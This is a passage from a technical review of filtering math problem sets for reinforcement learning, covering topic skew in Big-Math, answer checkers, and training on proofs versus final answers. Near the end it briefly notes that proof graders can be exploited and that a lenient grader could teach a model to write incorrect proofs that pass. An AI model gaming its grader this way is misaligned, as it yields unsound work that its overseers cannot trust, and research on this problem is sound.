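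Comparing a strong model with a weak one also helps. Reflection AI dropped questions on which the strong model did worse than the weak one, because such questions are more likely to have wrong reference answers. If only the weak model scores higher on the rewritten problem, the new version may be easier to guess, or the strong model may have had less room to improve.

### Checking a random sample by hand

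Models can share mistakes, so people should check a random sample of the problems that pass every other test. If a share p of the problems is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If reviewers find no faults in 300 problems, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. With no faults found, the limit is roughly 3/n. It rises quickly with each one:

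| Problems checked | Upper limit with no faults | With 1 fault | With 3 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A 1% fault rate would still leave 500 faulty problems in a collection of 50,000. The 1% limit also applies only to the collection as a whole. If 15 of the 300 sampled problems ask for m + n and all 15 are sound, up to 18% of such conversions could still be faulty. Each common type of conversion therefore needs its own sample.

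These limits assume reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only 80%, the limit of 1% becomes about 1.25%. Reviewers should solve each problem before they see the reference answer, since a quick reading would miss a fault like the one in the cubic example. Even published tests can contain faults. The experts who labeled solutions for Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong reference answer or conditions that nothing could satisfy.

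Correcting only the faults found in the sample leaves similar ones in the problems nobody checked, so the developer needs to fix the rewriting prompt, run it again and draw a new sample.

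## Which topics and skills the filtering removes

A collection can be lopsided even if every problem in it is sound. For example, proofs are more common in some topics than in others, so a rule that drops them changes the mix of topics. It also removes practice in some skills.

### Survival by source

Big-Math shows how uneven the losses can be, because Albalak and colleagues give the size of each source before and after filtering:

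| Source | Before | Kept as written | Share kept | Share kept, with rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 | 23% | 36% |
| Orca-Math (machine-written word problems) | 153,314 | 83,215 | 54% | 54% |
| Olympiads | 150,563 | 33,485 | 22% | 28% |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | 5,740 | 19% | 22% |
| MATH | 12,000 | 9,257 | 77% | 78% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 7,473 | 3,254 | 44% | 44% |
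| HARP (American competitions) | 4,780 | 2,996 | 63% | 63% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 4,428 | 2,478 | 56% | 56% |
| AMC and AIME | 4,070 | 78 | 2% | 48% |

Orca-Math's problems passed the filtering more than twice as often as those from the olympiads or the forum. Its share therefore grew from 24% of the raw collection to 41% of the problems kept as written. Adding the rewritten multiple-choice questions, nearly all from other sources, lowered its share to 33%.

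Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences. Omni-MATH is as advanced as the olympiad set, but a far larger share of its problems passed the filtering. Albalak and colleagues did not apply the solve-rate filter to Omni-MATH, HARP, MATH or GSM8K. They also used only the short-answer part of HARP, which should already have excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions.

The next table shows the percentage of the original problems in each of the four largest sources that matched each filter. A problem can match several filters.

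| | Orca-Math | School exams | Olympiads | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.8 | 35.0 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Multi-part | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 10.5 |
| Proof | 0.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Yes/no | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Reworded duplicate | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Any type filter or duplicate | 17.3 | 44.8 | 35.3 | 26.0 |
| Lost in other ways (at least) | 28.4 | 32.2 | 42.5 | 55.0 |

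The proof filter had the largest effect on the olympiad and forum problems and almost none on Orca-Math. The multi-part filter affected all four sources about equally, although most of its matches in Orca-Math came from text patterns alone and may be false alarms.

The last row is large because the first round of cleaning removed 179,948 problems before any type filter ran. That is 41% of all the problems lost before rewriting. Albalak and colleagues don't report this round's results by source.

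Big-Math's rule that a solution must contain exactly one boxed answer probably removed many proofs. The forum set included only problems whose text contained a box or a black square, the traditional mark for the end of a proof. A solution with a square but no box would have failed the rule, so the 15.3% in the table probably understates how many forum proofs the filtering removed.

Some of the removed problems were reworded duplicates, which make up nearly a third of Orca-Math's matches and most of those in MATH and GSM8K. Removing a true duplicate doesn't reduce variety because one copy stays, so Orca-Math lost less of its content than the table suggests. But the filter also sometimes grouped unrelated problems, and so removed distinct content.

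### The topics that remain

Albalak and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, assign each problem in the finished collection to a topic. These are ten of the 14 topics:

| Topic | Problems | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 85,555 | Orca-Math (66,563) |
| Algebra | 54,133 | school exams (23,282) |
| Geometry | 36,973 | school exams (12,813) |
| Statistics, including probability | 17,554 | rewritten questions (5,186) |
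| Calculus | 10,996 | school exams (6,169) |
| Number theory | 9,974 | olympiads (2,859) |
| Discrete mathematics | 8,134 | olympiads (3,347) |
| Linear algebra | 3,643 | rewritten questions (1,600) |
| Abstract algebra | 159 | olympiads (59) |
| Differential equations | 109 | olympiads (101) |

About a third of the problems are word problems, and only about one in a thousand is on abstract algebra or differential equations. These proportions are approximate because the counts for all 14 topics add up to 255,291, about 4,000 more than the number of problems in the collection.

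Albalak and colleagues also sorted the problems by the American Mathematical Society's classification of research fields, with very different results. The largest field is operations research, and about 10,000 problems fall under ordinary differential equations, field theory (a branch of abstract algebra) and optimal control. When they examined the operations research problems, they found that most were ordinary applications of algebra, geometry or statistics, such as the question about a book sold at a profit of 12%.

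Other labels in this classification look doubtful too. One problem gives the rule uₙ₊₂ = 2uₙ₊₁ + uₙ with u₃ = 9 and u₆ = 128, and asks for u₅. It is labelled number theory, but solving two linear equations gives the answer, 53. The shorter list of topics seems more believable for school mathematics, though its counts for rare topics could be far off.

### Inherited skew and added skew

A topic may be rare because the sources contained little of it or because the filters removed it more often than other topics. School exams, Orca-Math and olympiads make up 90% of Big-Math's raw collection. None of these sources is university coursework, so differential equations would have been rare even without filtering. By contrast, differential equations account for 32 of the 200 undergraduate problems in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of writing and checking proofs.

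Filtering removed a larger share of some sources than others, and a rough calculation shows how much this changed the mix of topics. Assuming that filtering didn't change the mix within any source, we can estimate the raw collection's mix by applying each source's final mix to its original size. By this estimate, word problems made up about 27% of the raw collection, compared with 34% of the finished one, so filtering raised their share by about 7 percentage points. Abstract algebra made up about 0.09% of the raw collection, or 580 problems, compared with 0.06% of the finished one. This suggests that the abundance of word problems and the scarcity of abstract algebra come mostly from the raw collection.

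The assumption is least plausible for topics that consist mainly of proofs. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 50 textbook exercises in each of six university subjects. Proofs make up 46 of the 50 exercises in abstract algebra and 42 in topology, but only 29 in mathematical analysis and 28 in probability. Removing all the proofs would leave four exercises in abstract algebra and 22 in probability. The researchers chose proof-heavy exercises, so proofs may be less common in ordinary textbooks. But if Big-Math's sources had a similar pattern, they contained far more than 580 abstract algebra problems.

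Measuring the added skew properly requires a comparison before and after filtering:

1. Remove duplicates, so that repeated problems don't count as lost material.
2. Label every remaining problem by source, topic and type of answer, using the same method throughout.
3. Run the filters one at a time and record what each removes.
4. Compare the survival rates of different topics within the same source.
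5. Have people check some of the labels, especially for rare topics.

Comparing the share of problems that survive in each topic shows whether the filters changed the balance between topics. For example, if 30% of olympiad problems survive in algebra but only 10% in geometry, the filters have shifted the balance toward algebra. Labeling only a random sample would take less work, but a sample of 10,000 problems would contain only about ten from a topic that makes up 0.1% of the collection. Albalak and colleagues report topics only for the finished collection, so this comparison is not available for Big-Math.

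Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison for their filter, which removes faulty questions. The problems that passed it had nearly the same mix of topics and difficulty levels as the problems that experts considered sound.

A difficulty filter had a much larger effect. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) kept only the DeepMath-103K problems rated at least 8.5 out of 10 for difficulty, which cut the set from about 103,000 to 5,399. The share of calculus problems fell, while the shares of differential geometry, topology and abstract algebra rose. Selecting for difficulty can therefore favor the topics that a proof filter tends to remove. But the ratings came from a language model, which may rate a problem as harder simply because its vocabulary is advanced.

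Rules that drop a problem when no attempt matches its reference answer probably have the opposite effect. Within Big-Math, Llama-3.1-8B had its lowest solve rates in differential equations, discrete mathematics and abstract algebra, so such a rule would tend to remove more problems from these topics. This is an inference, because the published solve rates cover only the problems that the filtering kept.

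### How other training sets compare

The sets in this table differ in both their sources and their types of answer:

| Set | Main source | Topics | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math (2025) | school exams, word problems, olympiads | one third word problems, very little university algebra | numbers and expressions |
| DAPO-Math-17K (2025) | competition sites and the web | similar to other sets from common sources | integers only |
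| DeepMath-103K (2025) | Math StackExchange, a question site | from prealgebra to field theory and differential equations | about 39% integers |
| OpenMathReasoning (2025) | Art of Problem Solving forum, without its middle-school section | mainly competition mathematics | 48% from converted proofs |
| DeepMath-Hard (2026) | the hardest DeepMath-103K problems | more topology and abstract algebra, less calculus | one checkable answer each |
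| TOME-Math (2026) | 2,118 textbooks | 29 university subjects | proofs, for fine-tuning |

(DeepMath-Hard is the selection by Kazakov and Javat, and TOME-Math is the training set by Fang and colleagues.)

He et al. compared the problems in DeepMath-103K with those in DAPO-Math-17K and several other sets, using similarity scores like those that detect reworded duplicates. The other sets covered much the same range of problems, even though different teams had built them. DeepMath-103K looked clearly different, and about 82,800 of its problems appeared in none of the others. He et al. attribute the difference to the sources, since most other sets reuse the same competition problems. This suggests that a developer who wants different topics should look for new sources before adjusting the filters.

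The filtering described in *MiroMind-M1* removed 94% of the candidate problems, leaving 62,000. Its rules excluded proofs and answers written as sentences, so they also removed questions that ask for an explanation in words.

The way a checker works may also affect the mix of topics. *RealMath* (2025) turns theorems from research papers into questions with one fixed answer. Combinatorics supplied 28.9% of the questions in one collection, and *RealMath* suggests that combinatorics theorems are more likely to have such answers. The figure may also reflect how many combinatorics papers were in the original set.

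*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) describes an olympiad test with both short-answer problems and problems written in Lean. Geometry makes up 33 of the 100 easier short-answer problems but only 15 of the 150 Lean problems, while algebra makes up 25 and 79. People selected the problems, so the checker may not be the only reason for the difference. But a developer who replaces short answers with formal proofs could end up with gaps in different topics.

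### Changes that topic counts don't show

A balanced set of topics can still cover a narrow range of tasks. IMO-AnswerBench has 100 problems each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, but the answers to its geometry problems are mostly angles and side lengths, which *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* attributes to the short-answer format. Chen and colleagues also roughly kept the usual proportions of the four topics when they converted olympiad problems to integer answers, but the solver no longer had to write a proof.

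The table below links missing skills to the rules that remove them. "Measured" means researchers counted the affected problems, and "argued" means the link follows from how the rule works.

| Skill | Responsible rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | proof filter | measured: 40,509 matches in Big-Math |
| Showing that a list of solutions is complete | reward for the final list alone | argued |
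| Giving a construction or counterexample | single-answer rule, yes/no and proof filters | argued |
| Reading a figure | filters for images and drawing code | measured in part: 625 problems, 13% of HARP |
| Building on an earlier part | multi-part filter | measured in part: 87,984 matches, but not all have linked parts |
| Noticing that a question is faulty | filters for unclear or unsolvable problems | argued |

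The measured figures are counts of problems, so they don't directly show which skills the filtering removes. A short-answer problem may still require a long argument, so dropping proof problems doesn't remove all practice in deductive reasoning. Sorting problems by the skill they require is difficult. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes training a small model to write proofs, includes a prompt for having GPT-5-Nano identify purely computational problems so that they could be excluded, but the labels were too noisy to use.

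Checking only the final answer doesn't test whether a solver can prove that a list of solutions is complete. For example, "Find all primes p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime" passes Big-Math's proof filter because it has a short answer, 3. Proving that there are no others requires noticing that one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. The problem stays in the training set, but a solver who tries the first few primes and stops earns the same reward as one who proves the list is complete.

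**Constructions and counterexamples.** If a problem asks for ten consecutive composite numbers, both 114 to 123 and 11! + 2 to 11! + 11 are correct, but a single stored answer matches only one of them. Asking for the smallest such numbers leaves only 114 to 123, which a solver can find in a list of primes without thinking to use a factorial. In the test by Fang and colleagues, 18 of the 300 textbook exercises are constructions.

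Some counterexample problems can be rewritten so that the solver still has to find a counterexample. "Is n² + n + 41 prime for every positive integer n?" is a yes/no question, so Big-Math's filters would drop it. A rewritten version could ask for the smallest positive integer n for which the expression is not prime. The answer is 40, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 41².

**Figures.** *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a text-only reasoning model, describes removing every problem that refers to an image. The olympiad test in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* instead describes figures in words where possible. A description preserves the geometry, but the solver no longer has to read the figure. RLVR can use problems with figures if the model can process images. *DeepVision-103K* (2026) describes a training set that pairs each image with a question and one checkable answer.

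In a textbook exercise, part (a) may ask for a general result that part (b) applies to a particular case. Filtering out such exercises removes practice in recognizing that the result from (a) is useful in (b). Long single-part questions also require intermediate results, but there the solver practices a different skill, deciding which results to look for.

The filters remove every unsolvable problem they can find, so an attempt that ends with "this question has no answer" almost never earns a reward.

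## What the narrowed training set does to models, and what can be done

Gaps in a training set matter less if skills learned on one kind of problem carry over to another. Skills carry over well between different forms of answer, but the evidence that they carry over from short answers to proofs is weaker.

### A training set of complex answers

RLVR sets contain few answers such as matrices or piecewise functions (functions with different formulas on different ranges), partly because simple checkers struggle with them. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection to fill this gap. It has 248,748 problems in mathematics and physics, and every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did most of the work:

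1. The researchers took 9,573 topics from standard classifications of mathematics and physics.
2. For each topic, the model described 40 skills that a problem could test, or 382,920 in total.
3. It wrote a problem for each skill, with a randomly chosen form of answer, and revised those that only tested recall.
4. It screened out problems that were incomplete, asked several questions, didn't require the intended form of answer or gave too much away.
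5. It solved each remaining problem eight times. If at least five answers agreed, their shared answer became the reference answer. Otherwise, the researchers dropped the problem.

Counting how many answers agree is difficult because "x > 2" and "(2, ∞)" can be the same answer. The model therefore compared all 28 pairs among the eight answers. Sometimes it matched the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. A program then reversed verdicts that conflicted with too many others.

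This vote can confirm a mistake that GPT-OSS-120B makes often, and requiring five matches in eight also removes many hard problems.

The researchers trained four models on the set with GRPO, making 32 attempts per problem. A full pass takes about 8 million attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers. The main test was PrincipiaBench, which has 2,158 questions. (The introduction gives 2,558, but the researchers started with 2,286 and removed 128 that gave unstable verdicts.)

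| Model | PrincipiaBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 12.75 → 22.87 | 8.02 → 15.52 | 3.65 → 10.73 | 27.40 → 39.71 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 3.75 → 19.05 | 0.83 → 18.33 | 0.63 → 20.73 | 11.74 → 33.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11.31 → 29.66 | 12.50 → 22.71 | 10.21 → 23.96 | 18.09 → 43.56 |
| Qwen3-4B (already trained to reason) | 41.23 → 48.45 | 71.88 → 81.06 | 64.90 → 78.12 | 53.70 → 57.48 |

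Every model improved on every test, including AIME, where answers are integers, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The paper reports gains of 12.31 to 25.47 points on GPQA-Diamond, but that range omits the last model's gain of 3.78 points.

The largest gains probably overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. OctoThinker and Qwen3-4B-Base scored below that before training, which suggests that many of their responses contained no usable answer. About 7 of the 25 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained only brought it up to the level of guessing.

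### How much the form of the answer matters

These gains show that training on complex answers helps with other forms, but ordinary training problems might have helped as much. The best comparison uses DeepScaleR, which consists of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set with the same checker, GPT-OSS-120B:

| Training set | PrincipiaBench | SuperGPQA, with options | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Overall average |
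|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.31 | 20.46 | 18.09 | 12.50 | 10.21 | 13.31 |
| DeepScaleR | 26.42 | 45.32 | 46.14 | 24.17 | 22.29 | 30.45 |
| Principia Collection | 29.66 | 45.53 | 43.56 | 22.71 | 23.96 | 31.80 |

(The overall average counts the four sources of PrincipiaBench separately. The paper prints 27.42 as DeepScaleR's PrincipiaBench score, but its scores on the four sources average 26.42.)

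Most of the skill of deriving complex answers seems to transfer from training on simple ones, and practice with complex answers adds a smaller gain. Training on DeepScaleR, whose problems have simple answers, raised scores on PrincipiaBench by 15.1 points, or 82% of the 18.35 points gained by training on the Principia Collection. The researchers' own set with numerical answers, which covers the same topics as the Principia Collection, produced 87% of that gain. The researchers nevertheless conclude that problems with simple answers are not enough to teach a model to derive complex ones.

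Even that smaller gain may have other causes. DeepScaleR covers competition mathematics, while the Principia Collection covers graduate-level mathematics and physics, as does much of PrincipiaBench. The problems also differ in difficulty and in who wrote them. The numerical set controls for topic, but its problems are different and may be easier or harder.

The comparisons with WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions drawn from web pages, are less informative. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Aggarwal and colleagues used a model that another team had trained on that set with its own settings. It scored 25.34 on PrincipiaBench. They trained OctoThinker on WebInstruct-Verified themselves, but the printed results match those for DeepScaleR to two decimal places on six of eight tests, almost certainly because of a copying error.

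The same study supports leaving out multiple-choice questions. The researchers combined their sets in two ways, either training one model on all of them or training separate copies and averaging the copies' parameters:

| Forms of answer | One model trained on all | Separate copies averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Complex expressions and numbers | 29.92 | 33.23 |
| Complex expressions, numbers and multiple choice | 28.39 | 31.95 |

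Adding multiple-choice questions lowered the overall average by 1.5 points with the first method and 1.3 with the second. The advantage of averaging is harder to interpret, because training two or three copies probably took more computing time than training one model.

### Transfer between subjects

Some skills carry over even between subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a model trained on mathematics problems that included almost no programming gained 24.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Training instead on chat requests, with a reward model that used no reference answers, raised the score by 23.8 points. The chat-trained model also scored 79.2 on MATH-500, against 79.8 for the model trained on mathematics.

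Better formatting explains little of the improvement on MATH-500. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while answers with sound reasoning but faulty formatting fell only from 1.8% to at most 0.8%. A few missing topics may therefore make little difference to scores on an ordinary mathematics test. On the hardest competition problems, though, training on mathematics still had a small advantage.

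Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, suggest one way this transfer could work. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' top choices for the next token differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at just those positions recovered 90.5% of its advantage on 120 AIME problems. If many of these choices are general, such as checking a result or trying another method, they would help in many subjects. But that is speculation, and such choices can't supply a theorem the model has never learned.

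### Final answers and proofs

In 2025, researchers repeatedly found that models with good final answers wrote poor proofs, as Sheng and colleagues did in their inequality test. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained on final answers also often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

*QED-Nano*, from April 2026, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on proofs, with no answer-only questions. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with GRPO on a selection from about 5,000 olympiad problems. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking guide, which a smaller model used to grade the proofs.

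| Model | Short answers | Proofs, first test | Proofs, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 55.8 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitating proofs | 57.5 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on proofs | 67.5 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, for comparison | 67.0 | 27.6 | 26.1 |

(The tests are IMO-AnswerBench, IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench.)

Training on proofs raised the short-answer score by nearly 12 points, and 10 of those came from reinforcement learning. The finished model scores almost the same as the larger Qwen3-30B on short answers but 12 to 19 points higher on proofs, so a good short-answer score doesn't guarantee equally good proofs.

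This experiment doesn't measure transfer in the other direction, from final answers to proofs. An experienced evaluator read some of the original model's proofs and found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications. *QED-Nano* attributes these flaws to too much training for final answers, but doesn't test this explanation.

A small experiment by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, measured the effect of final-answer training on reasoning directly. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on school word problems:

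| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 54% | 40% |
| Share of steps that match a stored solution | 64% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61% | 60% |

Both the final-answer reward and the step reward improved accuracy but made the reasoning less valid. The abstract reports more valid steps for the step reward, but the detailed results contradict this. The last column comes from only 45 questions, so it is weak evidence. At most, it suggests that answers can improve while the reasoning gets worse, and that rewarding individual steps doesn't necessarily prevent this.

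A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for final answers and the other for complete proofs, and then compare the proofs they write. No published study seems to have done this at a useful scale.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

The best models no longer write proofs as weak as those of 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and that people reviewed the grades. The same study found that models still often claim to prove false statements, so writing good proofs and recognizing a false claim are partly separate skills.

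Models have since solved major open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL, two famous problems in theoretical computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement in November of a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic models, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

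*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean certificates and only 21% were counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so the results are not lucky short answers.

But these results are weak evidence of how final-answer training affects proofs, because the companies have published little about how they trained the models. The training may have included graded proofs, formal proofs, short answers or all three. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the 372 results. The results show that models can write excellent proofs, but not that they can learn to do so without proofs in the training set.

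### Remedies by cost and evidence

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show rare topics more often | more repetition | no direct test |
| Generate problems on rare topics | millions of model solutions | small gain over competition problems |
| Use a stronger checker | a model's verdict on many answers | large gain for complex answers, small for simple ones |
| Grade proofs as well as answers | a long model response per attempt | clear gains on proofs |
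| Test constructions with a program | a separate test for each theorem | gains in one study |

**Showing rare topics more often** takes almost no effort, but it doesn't add new material. Big-Math has only 159 abstract algebra problems. For these to make up 5% of a training run as long as one pass through the collection, each would have to appear about 79 times, and the model might memorize the answers. Topic labels for rare subjects are also unreliable. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports large differences between related fields in how well models write university-level proofs, and suggests that the amount of training data in each field could be a cause. This is a reason to try showing rare topics more often, though it doesn't establish that doing so works.

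Generating problems can supply new material on any topic that the writing model knows. For the Principia Collection, eight attempts at each of the 382,920 initial problems would produce about 3 million solutions and require up to 10.7 million comparisons between answers. The actual totals were lower because the model screened out some problems first. The overall gain over DeepScaleR, which already existed, was only 1.35 points. Generation therefore makes most sense for subjects that human-written sources barely cover, with experts checking a sample.

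**Using a stronger checker.** Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on both sets with three checkers. These are the overall averages:

| Checker | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker changed the result by less than 2 points when most answers were numerical, but it determined whether training worked when the answers were complex. Training with General-Verifier left the model worse than before, even though General-Verifier agreed with human judgments on 83% of difficult comparisons. A developer who wants to keep complex answers should therefore try the checker in a short training run as well as on a fixed test.

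A strong checker is needed for only some answers. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) first tried to match answers using a text comparison and Math-Verify, then sent only the unmatched ones to GPT-OSS-120B.

**Grading proofs as well as answers.** Li and colleagues first trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 8,967 problems with checkable answers, then added 16,287 problems without them, mainly proofs. In the second stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded complete solutions to all these problems except those in physics, giving each a 0 or a 1 as a reward. Without this stage, they would have had to drop 64% of their problems.

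The finished model scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench without extra rounds of checking and revision. It had also imitated about 338,000 worked examples, so the score doesn't measure the effect of grading alone. The researchers warn that grading proofs takes more resources and is easier for a model to exploit. Before grading, they replaced responses that contained stray formatting marks or severe repetition with a safe default response, because such faults can confuse the grader.

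Proof grading can also help a large model that is already strong. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA's Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 9,597 proof problems that it had solved in one to three of four attempts. On 30 olympiad problems, with up to eight rounds of writing, checking and revising, the original model scored 162 out of 210 and the trained version scored 180. The grader needed only 16 of the 272 four-processor machines used for training, about 6%.

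A small team can use a smaller grader. In preliminary tests for *QED-Nano*, a 20-billion-parameter model with a marking guide graded nearly as well as a 120-billion-parameter one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models graded proofs more accurately and consistently when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving from using a smaller model.

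How strict the grader should be depends on its purpose. When Moshkov and colleagues searched for proofs, they stopped only if all 16 verdicts on a proof were positive. In a test on 300 proofs that were hard to judge, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. A rule requiring only 12 positive verdicts accepted 25.4% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 30.9% of the correct ones.

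Rejecting correct proofs does little harm in a search, because the search can keep them for later rounds. In training, a rule this strict would leave most correct proofs unrewarded. If the errors were random, the share of the learning signal that remains, J, would be about 0.18 under the strict rule and 0.44 under the looser one. But the looser rule accepts a quarter of the incorrect proofs, and a model in training could learn to write more proofs like those.

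Adding graders doesn't remove mistakes they all share. At the 2026 IMO, the system by Moshkov and colleagues scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Both its own grader and a separate panel of three models from other companies had estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems, on which the official graders gave one point each.

When a problem asks for a counterexample, a program can often test the proposed object instead of comparing it with a stored answer. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the program could accept 40, 41 or any other n that gives a composite number, so the problem wouldn't need to ask for the smallest.

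*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model using a separate test of this kind for each theorem. The training also improved short answers to school word problems, although it included no such problems. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83% before training, 82% after the model imitated examples and 88% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 13% to 65%, but much of that gain came from learning to present answers in the required format.
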